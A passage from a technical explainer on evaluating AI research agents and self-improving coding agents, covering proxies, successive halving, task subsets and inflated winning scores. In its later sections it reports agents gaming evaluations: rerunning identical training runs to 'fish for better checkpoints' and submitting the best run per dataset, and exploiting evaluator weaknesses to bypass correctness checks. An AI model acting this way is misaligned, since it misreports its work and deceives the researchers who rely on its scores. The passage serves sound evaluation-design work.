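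Both guides recommend partial credit for programs that run but fail some tests. A program that passes four out of five tests gets 0.8 for correctness, so the search can treat it as closer to a solution than one that passes none. The penalty for failed tests still has to outweigh any gain in performance. Suppose a correct program is twice as fast as the original and scores 2, while an incorrect one is ten times as fast and fails a fifth of its tests. If the evaluator subtracts a penalty λ multiplied by the share of failed tests, the incorrect program scores 10 − 0.2λ, which is lower than 2 only if λ is greater than 40.

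Zhang and colleagues give much more detailed feedback. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the agent failed, the agent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement, which the agent implements in its own code. Showing o1 the private tests makes cheating possible, because the new code could contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Memorised SWE-bench answers also would not explain why the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

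In Weng and colleagues' system, every agent in a group receives the failure records of the others as well as its own. The system scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 percent for their version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a similar number of new agents. It also needed an average of 1.4 rounds to fix bugs in an agent's framework, compared with 5. Shared feedback is a plausible explanation, but it may not account for the whole gap because the two systems also choose parents differently.

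### Evolving agents without scoring them

All the systems above spend much of their budget on scoring candidates. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ELITE, that drops those scores from the search. In each round, an LLM reads the current agent's code and suggests seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately, starting from the same code. The LLM then compares the seven new versions, decides which changes work well together and builds one new agent that combines them. No version attempts a benchmark task until the search is over.

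ELITE still uses the earliest stages. A script checks that each version compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files. The combined agent replaces the current one only if it also passes short tests of its main functions. The starting agent averaged 62.7 percent across three coding benchmarks. Ten rounds of ELITE raised this to 76.1 percent, but without the checks it fell to 52.0 percent. One likely reason is that ELITE keeps only one agent at a time, so a broken version becomes the starting point for all later rounds.

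Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. The table below gives the results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmark scores are averages over three runs of each system, but the task attempts, hours and costs for the two Gödel machines come from a single run of each.

| | ELITE | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
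|---|---|---|---|
| Task attempts used to score candidates | 0 | 810 | 800 |
| Hours | 4.9 | 43.2 | 15.7 |
| Estimated cost | $8 | $45 | $30 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but these figures depend on how much work ran in parallel. ELITE worked on up to seven changes at once, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made one at a time. The differences in cost, about sixfold and fourfold respectively, depend less on this.

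The other two systems used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and they did slightly better than ELITE on those tasks. ELITE did better on the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used. This fits the worry that repeatedly scoring agents on the same tasks produces agents that suit those tasks in particular. Ren and colleagues also tested a variant that kept ELITE's seven versions but selected the one with the highest score on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The final agent reached 91.7 percent on that benchmark but only 70.0 and 62.0 percent on the other two, which fits the same worry. However, they ran this variant only once, and an 8-point difference on a 50-task benchmark is only four tasks.

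ELITE also relies on an LLM to recognise useful changes by reading the code. This is plausible when the changes are to a coding agent. One change, for example, made the agent's command tool report whether a command had failed, and a programmer would see the benefit without a benchmark. It is much harder to tell from a diff whether a new learning rate will lower the bits per byte in the running example, so the case for skipping the scores is weaker there.

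Even for coding agents, the method mostly postpones testing rather than removing it. Ren and colleagues later tested the successive agents from one run and found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the score. ELITE could not detect this during the search, so anyone who plans to use the final agent still needs to run it on a benchmark first.

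## When a small test predicts the full benchmark

Few systems skip scoring altogether, as ELITE does. Most rely on a proxy, such as a short training run, a small model or a handful of tasks. A proxy can work even if its scores are far from the full benchmark's, because it only has to put the candidates in roughly the right order for the promotion rule to pick the best ones.

### The right order with the wrong scores

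Suppose four candidates from the running example each get a five-minute run on a small model and a full-length run on a larger one, with the following scores in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Candidate | Five-minute run | Full-length run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0.742 |
| B | 0.996 | 0.748 |
| C | 0.994 | 0.751 |
| D | 1.004 | 0.760 |

The five-minute scores all differ from the full-length scores by about a quarter of a bit, but they rank the candidates in the same order except that B and C swap places. If the researcher promotes only the top candidate, it is the best one. If they promote the top two, they get A and C and lose B, but C's full-length score is only 0.003 worse than B's.

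Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. One version, Kendall's τ, compares the candidates in pairs. Four candidates form six pairs, and here five pairs are in the same order in both columns and one (B and C) is not. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

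Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, points out that the proxy orders a random pair correctly with probability (τ + 1) / 2. Here that is 0.83, or five pairs out of six.

Another version, Spearman's ρ, uses each candidate's position in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a candidate's two positions and n is the number of candidates, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

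B and C are each off by one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ is usually higher than τ for the same two rankings, so a ρ from one study is not comparable with a τ from another.

A high correlation can hide mistakes among the best candidates. If the proxy had swapped A and B instead of B and C, τ and ρ would be the same, but the researcher would have promoted the wrong winner. The problem grows with the number of candidates. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, of which only 45 are between two of the ten best. A proxy could rank the ten best in reverse order and still have a τ of 0.98 if it ordered every other pair correctly. In a search run by an agent, clearly bad changes are common and easy to rank, so they can raise the correlation without helping the researcher choose between good ones. A more direct measure is how many of the ten best candidates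 the researcher would promote using the proxy.

To calculate either measure, the researcher needs scores from both tests for the same candidates. Using only promoted candidates is misleading because it leaves out any good ones that the proxy rejected. Running, say, 12 candidates from across the range of proxy scores on the full benchmark gives a fairer check, and takes 240 GPU-hours at 20 GPU-hours each.

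### Successive halving

A researcher can use several proxies of increasing length instead of trusting one short run. Successive halving, a standard algorithm for this, trains every candidate briefly, drops the worst, gives the rest more time and repeats until one is left. The original version drops half the candidates in each round. The version below keeps the best quarter and multiplies the training time by four.

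| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

The whole procedure takes 256 minutes, while training all 64 candidates for 64 minutes each would take 4,096. Every round takes the same total time because the number of candidates falls by the same factor as the training time per candidate rises. The ranking after one minute is the least reliable, but it only has to keep the best candidate in the top 16.

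The total falls to 208 minutes if each run can continue from the model saved in the previous round. The second round, for example, then adds only three minutes per candidate. This isn't always possible, because many training scripts lower the learning rate towards zero over the planned length of the run, so a finished one-minute run isn't the same as the first minute of a four-minute run.

### Slow starters

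Successive halving can discard the better candidate when learning curves cross. A learning curve shows how a candidate's score changes with training time. Suppose candidate E scores 1.00 + 0.30/√t bits per byte after t minutes, and candidate F scores 0.95 + 0.45/√t, where lower is better. F is worse than E for the first 9 minutes and better after that.

| Minutes | Candidate E | Candidate F |
|---|---|---|
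| 1 | 1.300 | 1.400 |
| 4 | 1.150 | 1.175 |
| 16 | 1.075 | 1.063 |
| 64 | 1.038 | 1.006 |

The curves cross after nine minutes, when both candidates score 1.10. If at least 16 other candidates score better than 1.40 after one minute, successive halving drops F before the curves cross. Starting with four-minute runs would quadruple the first round's time and still put E ahead of F.

F might be a larger model, which completes fewer training steps per minute but can learn more in the end. It might also use a lower learning rate, or a method that stops the model from memorising its training text, which helps little until the model has seen the same text several times.

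The researcher usually doesn't know where the curves cross, so Hyperband extends successive halving by running it several times on different groups of candidates. One group is large and starts with very short runs, while the others are smaller and start with longer ones. With a maximum of 64 minutes and the same factor of four, the groups are as follows.

| New candidates | Rounds (candidates × minutes) | Total minutes |
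|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 × 1, 16 × 4, 4 × 16, 1 × 64 | 256 |
| 22 | 22 × 4, 5 × 16, 1 × 64 | 232 |
| 8 | 8 × 16, 2 × 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 × 64 | 256 |

In the last two groups, the first comparison comes after the curves have crossed, so F would beat E. But including these groups means Hyperband tests only 98 candidates in 1,000 minutes, compared with about 250 if it repeated the first group's procedure for the same time.

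Hyperband is better at protecting a type of idea than at protecting any single candidate. Only 12 of the 98 candidates start with runs of 16 minutes or more, so if the researcher assigns candidates to groups at random, F has about a 12 percent chance of a long first run. But if the agent proposes many slow starters, a few will probably get one. If the winners of the last two groups regularly beat the winner of the first, the researcher can conclude that the one-minute runs are eliminating good candidates.

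### What autoresearch found on a small model

Karpathy's *autoresearch* is a useful test of proxies because its results were later part of a full benchmark. It is a simplified version of his *nanochat* (2025), a program for training small language models. The main target in *nanochat* is the time needed on eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a model that beats GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) on CORE, a score that combines 22 language tests. A model of that quality needs about 24 to 26 layers, but for quick experiments Karpathy prefers to train a 12-layer model for about five minutes.

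nanochat's *Leaderboard*, his notes on each record, attributes every improvement in the record of 9 March 2026 to a private version of *autoresearch* that worked on a 12-layer model. Moved to 24 layers, the changes cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a reduction of 10.9 percent, which fits the 11 percent in Kahn's account of the 700 experiments and 20 changes.

Five identical runs averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2 and an average of 0.2571 for the previous record, so the faster training did not make the model worse. Most of the time saving came from training on less text. The changes made the model learn better, so Karpathy could cut the training text per parameter by about 8 percent. He stopped there because the score of 0.71808 bits per byte was only just better than the previous record's 0.71854.

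This is good evidence that the changes work as a group on a model with twice as many layers. It is much weaker evidence about each change, since a few of the 20 could account for most of the gain while others do nothing or hurt at 24 layers. It also doesn't show how well the proxy ranks candidates, because some of the about 680 changes the agent rejected on the small model might have helped the larger one.

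### What a fixed time limit favours

The five-minute limit in the public version of *autoresearch* makes runs comparable and, as Karpathy points out, leads the agent to the best model that a particular machine can train in that time.

The five-minute limit favors changes that make each training step faster. Suppose the original script completes 1,000 steps in that time and a new attention layer makes each step take 25 percent longer. The new version completes only 800 steps, so it has to learn more from each one to make up for the missing 200. If every run had 1,000 steps instead, the slower layer would look better than it is.

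The five-minute limit also favours small models and models that learn quickly, like candidate E. A model too large to learn much in that time will lose, even if it would win after two hours. A faster processor can change the result, because it gives the larger model time for more training steps.

A time limit suits *nanochat* because its full benchmark also measures training time. It would work less well for a researcher who has a small collection of medical texts and plenty of computing time, and who wants the best possible model. A five-minute test would probably reject a change that helps the model learn more from each text but halves the training speed, even though that change could be the right one.

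### From small models to large ones

A change that works on a small model, even in a long run, may not work on a larger one, because the best value of a setting can depend on the model's size. One example in the nanochat notes is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update. Karpathy had tuned it to about 0.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on a 12-layer model, but found that a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. The larger batch also allowed slightly shorter training, and the record fell from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. An agent that tested only 12-layer models could have correctly rejected the larger batch for that size but missed an improvement of about 5 percent on the larger model.

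Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers. This follows *nanochat*'s general rule of accepting only changes that work for models of every depth. An agent can likewise propose a rule for a setting instead of a value that suits one model.

The size of a gain can also change as the model grows. Suppose one change saves 8 percent of the training time on a 6-layer model and 4 percent on a 12-layer model, while another saves 3 percent on both. The first looks better in both tests. But if its gain halves again at 24 layers, it will save only 2 percent. If the second change still saves 3 percent, the ranking will reverse with model size, as it did for E and F with training time. Testing at two small sizes can reveal the trend, although the trend may not continue.

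Developers later use some ideas from small models in much larger ones. One example is Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training). It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) classified the contest's accepted improvements by originality and put Muon in the top category because developers later used it for two large language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The lowest category included changes like upgrading a software library or lowering a limit on the model's output values from 30 to 15.

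Muon shows that a contest on a small model can produce an idea that matters at large scale, but not how often this happens. METR's top category requires wide adoption, so an equally original idea that failed on larger models could not qualify. Adoption also doesn't show how much of the original gain survived. A developer might use an optimiser that saves 5 percent on a large model even if it saved 30 percent on a small one.

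According to Kahn, Karpathy expects AI companies to use a swarm of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. This resembles successive halving, except that model size increases along with training time. Karpathy acknowledged that it would be much more complex in practice, as his own agent had to deal with only 630 lines of code.

### When the full benchmark is noisier than the proxy

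When a candidate does well on the proxy and badly on the full benchmark, the cause may be variation between training runs rather than a bad proxy. For the fourth record in the nanochat notes, Karpathy ran the same training command seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's score, although the average was above it. A researcher who ran the command only once could easily have concluded that the model had failed.

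Karpathy considers bits per byte a smoother measure than CORE. A proxy based on it could therefore rank two similar candidates more reliably than a single run of the full benchmark. If the full benchmark scores are mostly noise, their rank correlation with the proxy will be low however good the proxy is. Repeating the full benchmark for a few candidates shows whether noise could explain a low correlation.

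Bits per byte scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. The same record switched to a new dataset, and the score fell from 0.746 to 0.719. Karpathy warns that the two scores can't be compared, because some text is easier to predict than other text. If *autoresearch* didn't protect its data file, an agent could lower its score by picking repetitive documents.

### Testing agents on fewer tasks

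When the candidates are agents or scaffolds, the most common proxy is a subset of the benchmark's tasks, like the 10-task and 50-task stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Using a subset can save a lot of money. In the results Ndzomga analysed, the median run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost $163, and the most expensive cost $1,600.

Ndzomga keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't help to rank them. In item response theory, a standard model from educational testing, the amount of information a task gives about an agent's ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. This is 0.25 when half of the agents solve the task, 0.21 at 30 or 70 percent, and only 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent.

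Ndzomga tested the method on eight benchmarks with published results for every task. Each test used some agents' results to select tasks, then checked how well those tasks predicted the scores and ranking of the remaining agents. The remaining agents were chosen at random in some tests, and in others they all used the same scaffold or came later than the rest. On seven of the benchmarks, the 30–70 percent rule removed between 44 and 70 percent of the tasks. The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in that range, too few for the method to work.

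The table gives the average results when Ndzomga used the best of several selection methods for each benchmark. R² measures how accurately the subset predicts the full scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if they are no better than predicting the average score for every agent.

| Agents left out of the selection | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
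| Later agents | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of agents | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The subset predicts rankings much better than scores. Even with an unfamiliar scaffold, τ was 0.80, which means the subset ordered 90 percent of pairs correctly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best selection method, which a researcher wouldn't know in advance. Averaged over all the methods, τ for an unfamiliar scaffold was 0.73, or about 87 percent of pairs. The tasks in the subset also count towards the full score, so some agreement is inevitable.

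The 30–70 percent rule was the most reliable of the methods. Its average ρ across the seven benchmarks and the different tests was 0.94, and its lowest was 0.87. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did equally well, but the worst had a ρ of 0.54. The rule had no average advantage on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks in a command-line environment; both it and random selection averaged 0.98. On a web-browsing benchmark, the rule averaged 0.92 and random selection 0.81.

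More elaborate selection did not help. One method repeatedly added whichever task most improved its predictions for past agents, but it overfit to those agents, and its average ρ on the web-browsing benchmark was 0.61. Choosing the hardest tasks was even worse across the benchmarks overall, because most agents failed every one of those tasks.

The rule depends on past results. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must take the full benchmark before the rule can be used, and closer to 15 for a stable selection. The chosen tasks also go out of date when a new model solves nearly all of them, because they can no longer separate the best agents. The researcher then needs another full run to choose new tasks. This could happen quickly in a search meant to improve the agent.

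Ranking is also harder in a search than on a public leaderboard. Leaderboards include weak and strong agents, which are easy to tell apart, but successive versions of one scaffold may differ by only two or three percentage points. A subset that ranks a leaderboard well may therefore fail to identify the better version.

### Which tasks to keep

The best subset depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a version of Ndzomga's method, on ten agent benchmarks. They measured how closely each subset estimated an agent's success rate on the full benchmark and how many of the agent's failures it revealed. They did not test whether the subsets ranked the agents correctly.

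A method called Category Partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks when estimating success rates from 20 percent of the tasks. It groups tasks by features such as task type, software project and description length, then takes one task from each group in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. The early stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine instead take all their tasks from one or two projects.

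Category Partition isn't always better than random selection. On a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. This may be because it takes the longest task in each group first, and longer problems may be harder. The median agent had 46 failures on its subset and 37 on a random subset of the same size.

The version of Ndzomga's method did poorly on this test, with an error of 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1 on a benchmark of research reproduction. These errors are expected because the method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty. Most agents solve most of SWE-bench Verified, so this removes many easy tasks and lowers the agents' scores, while on the reproduction benchmark it raises scores by removing hard tasks that most agents fail. If the error is similar for every agent, the ranking can still be right, as it was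 for the four candidates at the start of this section. Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings, or scores adjusted to predict the full benchmark, instead of raw scores from the subset.

A researcher who wants to fix an agent may care more about finding its failures than about its score. To find failures, Asgari and colleagues had an LLM rate the difficulty of each task and chose the tasks rated hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way exposed a median of 53 failures, almost twice as many as 100 random tasks. However, the same tasks predicted the overall success rate poorly, with an error of 25.8 points.

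Hard tasks also tend to cost more to run. The full set of 500 tasks cost a median of about $225, the 100 from Category Partition cost $47, and the 100 that the LLM rated hardest cost $80. A fifth of the tasks can therefore cost more than a third of the full price, so cost estimates for a staged evaluation should use the price of the chosen tasks, not their number.

Whichever method the researcher uses, all candidates in a comparison should attempt the same tasks. If the subset happens to be too easy, every candidate's score rises, but the differences between candidates change less than the scores do. If each candidate got a new random subset, one could win just by getting easier tasks. Reusing the same tasks is also risky, because after hundreds of candidates the top score is probably partly due to luck.

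## Why a winning score needs a fresh test

The best score among hundreds of candidates usually overstates how good that candidate is, partly because the top score often goes to one that got a favourable seed or an easy set of tasks. A candidate can also score well by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator without doing the intended job. Retesting with new seeds exposes a lucky candidate, but one that exploits the evaluator will probably score just as well on every seed.

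### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to the training script and none of them has any effect. The researcher knows from many earlier runs that the original script averages 0.998 bits per byte and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.002. Each candidate gets one five-minute run. About half of them beat 0.998 by chance, and the best one scores about 0.993, so a change that does nothing appears to give a gain of 0.005.

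If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain of the best useless candidate is

σ × zₙ

where zₙ is the average highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Useless candidates (n) | zₙ | Expected gain of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0031 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0065 |

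The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging four seeds per candidate would halve both the noise and the inflation, but would require four times as many runs.

Even a strict promotion rule can accept a useless change when many are tested. The rule in *AutoScientists* immediately accepts a gain of more than 2σ. A useless change has only a 2.3 percent chance of gaining that much over the original script's average, but among 100 useless changes there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will. Later changes must then beat that lucky score. If the useless change scored 0.993, a later change with a real gain of 0.003 will be rejected because it will score about 0.995.

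### How much of a gain is real

In practice some changes help and others hurt. Suppose the true gains are spread around zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.001, half as large as the seed noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain of a candidate is

observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here the fraction is 0.001² / (0.001² + 0.002²), or one fifth. A fifth of the variance in the scores comes from the candidates, and the rest comes from the seeds. An observed gain of 0.005 therefore corresponds to an expected true gain of 0.001, with about a 13 percent chance that the change has no benefit or does harm.

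Running more seeds per candidate makes the observed gain more trustworthy, because averaging k runs replaces σ² in the formula with σ²/k. The fraction rises to a third with two seeds and to a half with four.

The researcher can estimate τ from the search itself by subtracting the seed variance from the variance of all the candidates' scores. If the scores have a variance of 0.000005 and the seeds account for 0.000004, the remaining 0.000001 is τ². This estimate is sensitive to small errors in σ. If σ were 0.0021 instead of 0.002, the same scores would imply an expected true gain of only 0.0006. The researcher should therefore run the original script many times to measure σ before relying on the formula.

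The formula also assumes that very large true gains are extremely rare. That doesn't fit a search like Safdar and Saadeldin's, in which one idea produced most of the improvement. A gain of 0.02 would be ten times the seed noise, so a researcher who cut it to a fifth would badly underestimate it. The formula is more useful for the many small gains that agents report.

On Polyglot, the best agent from Zhang and colleagues had a gain over the original agent that was about a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50-task subset. Luck in the selection could also explain this difference. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, scored almost the same on both. The best agent's score on the 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, which is roughly how much its score fell on the full benchmark.

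A lucky result can still be valid if the researcher wants the output itself. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) used an LLM to evolve programs for packing 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A computer can check the finished packing exactly, so it remains a record no matter how many attempts it took. Luck does matter for claims about the method that found the packing, so the paper gives both the mean and the best score across three seeds when it compares methods.

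### How many fresh runs a small gain needs

The number of new seeds needed to confirm a winner depends on the size of the gain the researcher hopes to detect. Suppose they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of size δ and a 5 percent chance of passing a useless change. If they already know the original script's average score precisely, the candidate needs about

(1.64 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 6.2 × σ² / δ²

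runs. The 1.64 sets the 5 percent error rate and the 0.84 sets the 80 percent chance of detection. If the original script needs new runs too, for example because the researcher is using a different machine, both versions need twice that number.

| True gain | Runs, original's average known | Runs of each version otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.0005 | 99 | 198 |

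A researcher who believes the observed gain of 0.005 would plan one run, but the expected true gain of 0.001 requires 25 runs, which take about two hours. If the original script also has to run again, the total is 100 runs, or more than eight hours.

Three fresh seeds are far too few, because they would detect such a gain only about 22 percent of the time. The gains they did detect would average about 0.0026, more than twice the true gain, because only lucky runs would pass. A small confirmation test can therefore produce another inflated score, especially if the researcher reports only the successful ones.

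Confirming such a small gain may not be worth two hours of computing time, which would be enough to test about 25 new ideas. The expected gain is positive, so keeping the change is a better bet than dropping it. This argument is reasonable if the change is harmless and the researcher only wants a better model. It is less convincing if the change makes the code much more complicated or the researcher wants to publish a claim that the change works.

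Confirming a group of changes together takes far fewer runs than confirming each one separately. If 25 changes each give a true gain of 0.001 and the gains add up, the total is 0.025, more than ten times the seed noise. A few runs of the combined version are enough to detect that gain, although they can't show which of the 25 changes contributed.

### Agents that pick their luckiest runs

An agent can also create selection inflation with a single idea, by repeating it until it gets a good score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found this in InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a method of post-training (further training of a model that has already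 learned from a large body of text) that beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Both agents struggled to make progress and instead repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset.

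Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the average more than choosing one run overall. Suppose an agent runs the same method ten times on four datasets, with independent noise of one percentage point in each score. If the agent picks the run with the best average, that average will be about 0.8 points too high. If it picks the best of the ten runs for each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high. The four scores may also come from four different models, in which case no single model achieves the reported result.

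Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch's correction. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15 percent when Epoch counted only the part of the method within the task's rules and compared the methods after similar training times. Sol's method made training much slower, so the fall from 35 to 15 percent doesn't measure selection inflation alone.

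InnovationEval covers a single research problem, and these results come from two models, so they can't show how often agents do this. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the agents intended to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently. The correction is the same in each case for a researcher deciding whether to use the method.

### The gap between validation and test scores

Rerunning a candidate with fresh seeds can't correct its score if the candidate suits the validation data in particular. This problem appears on MLE-bench, where agents build models for data-science competitions and submit predictions for test data whose answers they can't see. As an agent searches for a better model, it uses validation scores to decide which one to improve next. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that the gap between validation and test scores can misdirect this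 search.

Suppose model A is 90 percent accurate on the validation data but 86 percent accurate on the test data, while model B scores 89 and 88 percent. The agent chooses A because it has the higher validation score, and may spend the rest of its time refining it. The agent loses two points of test accuracy by choosing A, and also misses any improvements it would have found by starting from B.

The gap can come from luck in the training run or from fitting the validation data. To tell which, the researcher can retrain the winner with new seeds and score it on the same validation data. If the score falls, the original run was lucky. If the score holds on the validation data but falls on new data from the same source, the candidate has probably adapted to the validation data. Running more seeds per candidate would reduce the effect of luck, but dealing with adaptation requires new data or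 hiding the validation scores from the agent.

In *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), agents write and revise programs that choose actions in interactive environments. They receive detailed feedback only on a set of training cases. For each environment, the benchmark then scores every submitted version on 16 hidden validation cases and selects the one with the highest average. The agents never see these scores, so they can't adapt their programs to them. The winner's validation score is still too high on average because it is the best of several noisy scores, so the benchmark reports the winner's score on 32 other hidden cases.

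Some validation scores are too high because information from the test data has leaked into training. *ScienceFlow* mentions that another agent, MLE-STAR, includes a checker for such leaks. A leak is more serious than ordinary adaptation because it can raise both the validation and test scores, leaving no gap between them to reveal the problem.

### When a real score measures the wrong thing

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites programs for Nvidia processors to make them faster, had achieved speedups of 10 to 100 times. Other programmers found that some of the code was not doing the work properly. Sakana then acknowledged that the agent had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check. It strengthened the evaluator and said that it would revise its claims. The reported scores did come from the evaluator,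 so checking them against the logs would not have revealed the problem.

KernelBench, a benchmark that asks agents to write fast and correct programs for graphics processors, had weaknesses too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's tests covered too few kinds of input and that it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The paper also cites work by Lange and colleagues that found grading flaws that let agents bypass the correctness checks.

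A candidate's output can mislead even an evaluator that the agent can't edit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but specialists who worked with the system before the study had seen candidates exploit the function to get a high score. They had also seen scores creep up by chance during searches, without real progress.

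Bäuerle and colleagues therefore added a test stage before the main search, which can take days. The user runs the starting program and the evaluation function in an isolated environment and inspects the scores and a picture of the result. A separate AI agent looks for known ways to exploit the set-up. This should catch familiar weaknesses, but a long search can find new ones. If each candidate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the evaluator, the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates would do so would be 63 percent. That candidate's score could be far higher than luck would produce, and the promotion rule would then rank it first.

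The evaluator can also contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues found typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluation function for one mathematical problem, so AlphaEvolve had been solving a slightly different problem. They corrected the function and warned that their results were no longer comparable with AlphaEvolve's. For the circle-packing problem, the evaluator they used allowed circles to overlap by up to one millionth. To check whether their record depended on this, they reduced every radius by that amount. This lowered the sum of the 26 radii by 0.000026, while their result beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.00012, so the record did not depend on the allowed overlap.

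The researcher can find some weaknesses in a test by submitting a candidate that should fail. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that always returned an empty response succeeded on 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. For example, if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

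Even when an evaluator detects cheating, the researcher has to decide how to count it. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under another way of counting.

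The range is so wide partly because success rates can fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If counting cheating as success adds 20 points at every length, the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, doubles four times and becomes 16 times as long. A time horizon for such a model therefore means little unless the reader knows whether cheating counted as success.

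How often agents exploit evaluators is uncertain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite work in which agents tampered with evaluation code or leaked held-out data when they had the opportunity. But in the 540 judgments of agent-written research that they analysed, an LLM judge almost never found overt cheating, such as leaks from the test set. The findings may differ because the agents had different opportunities to cheat, or because the judge missed some exploits.

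### A protocol for the confirmation run

Confirming a winning score requires an evaluator that the agent can't edit and held-out data that it can't read. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovative solutions, lets the agent run a validator, which checks whether a solution meets the requirements, but hides the scoring code, the evaluation data and the known solutions. The AutoResearchExam benchmark from Bespoke Labs runs the agent's work and the verification in separate containers (isolated software environments).

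If a candidate exploited a weakness in the search evaluator, the exploit will probably work again on an exact copy of that evaluator, even if the confirmation runs in isolation. The researcher should therefore add a check that wasn't used in the search, such as a second correctness test written by someone else. A person should also read the winning diff, which takes only minutes for a single candidate.

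The researcher also needs to fix the details before seeing any results. In the running example, they could write down the following plan:

- The candidate and the original script each get 50 five-minute runs, with seeds 1001 to 1050.
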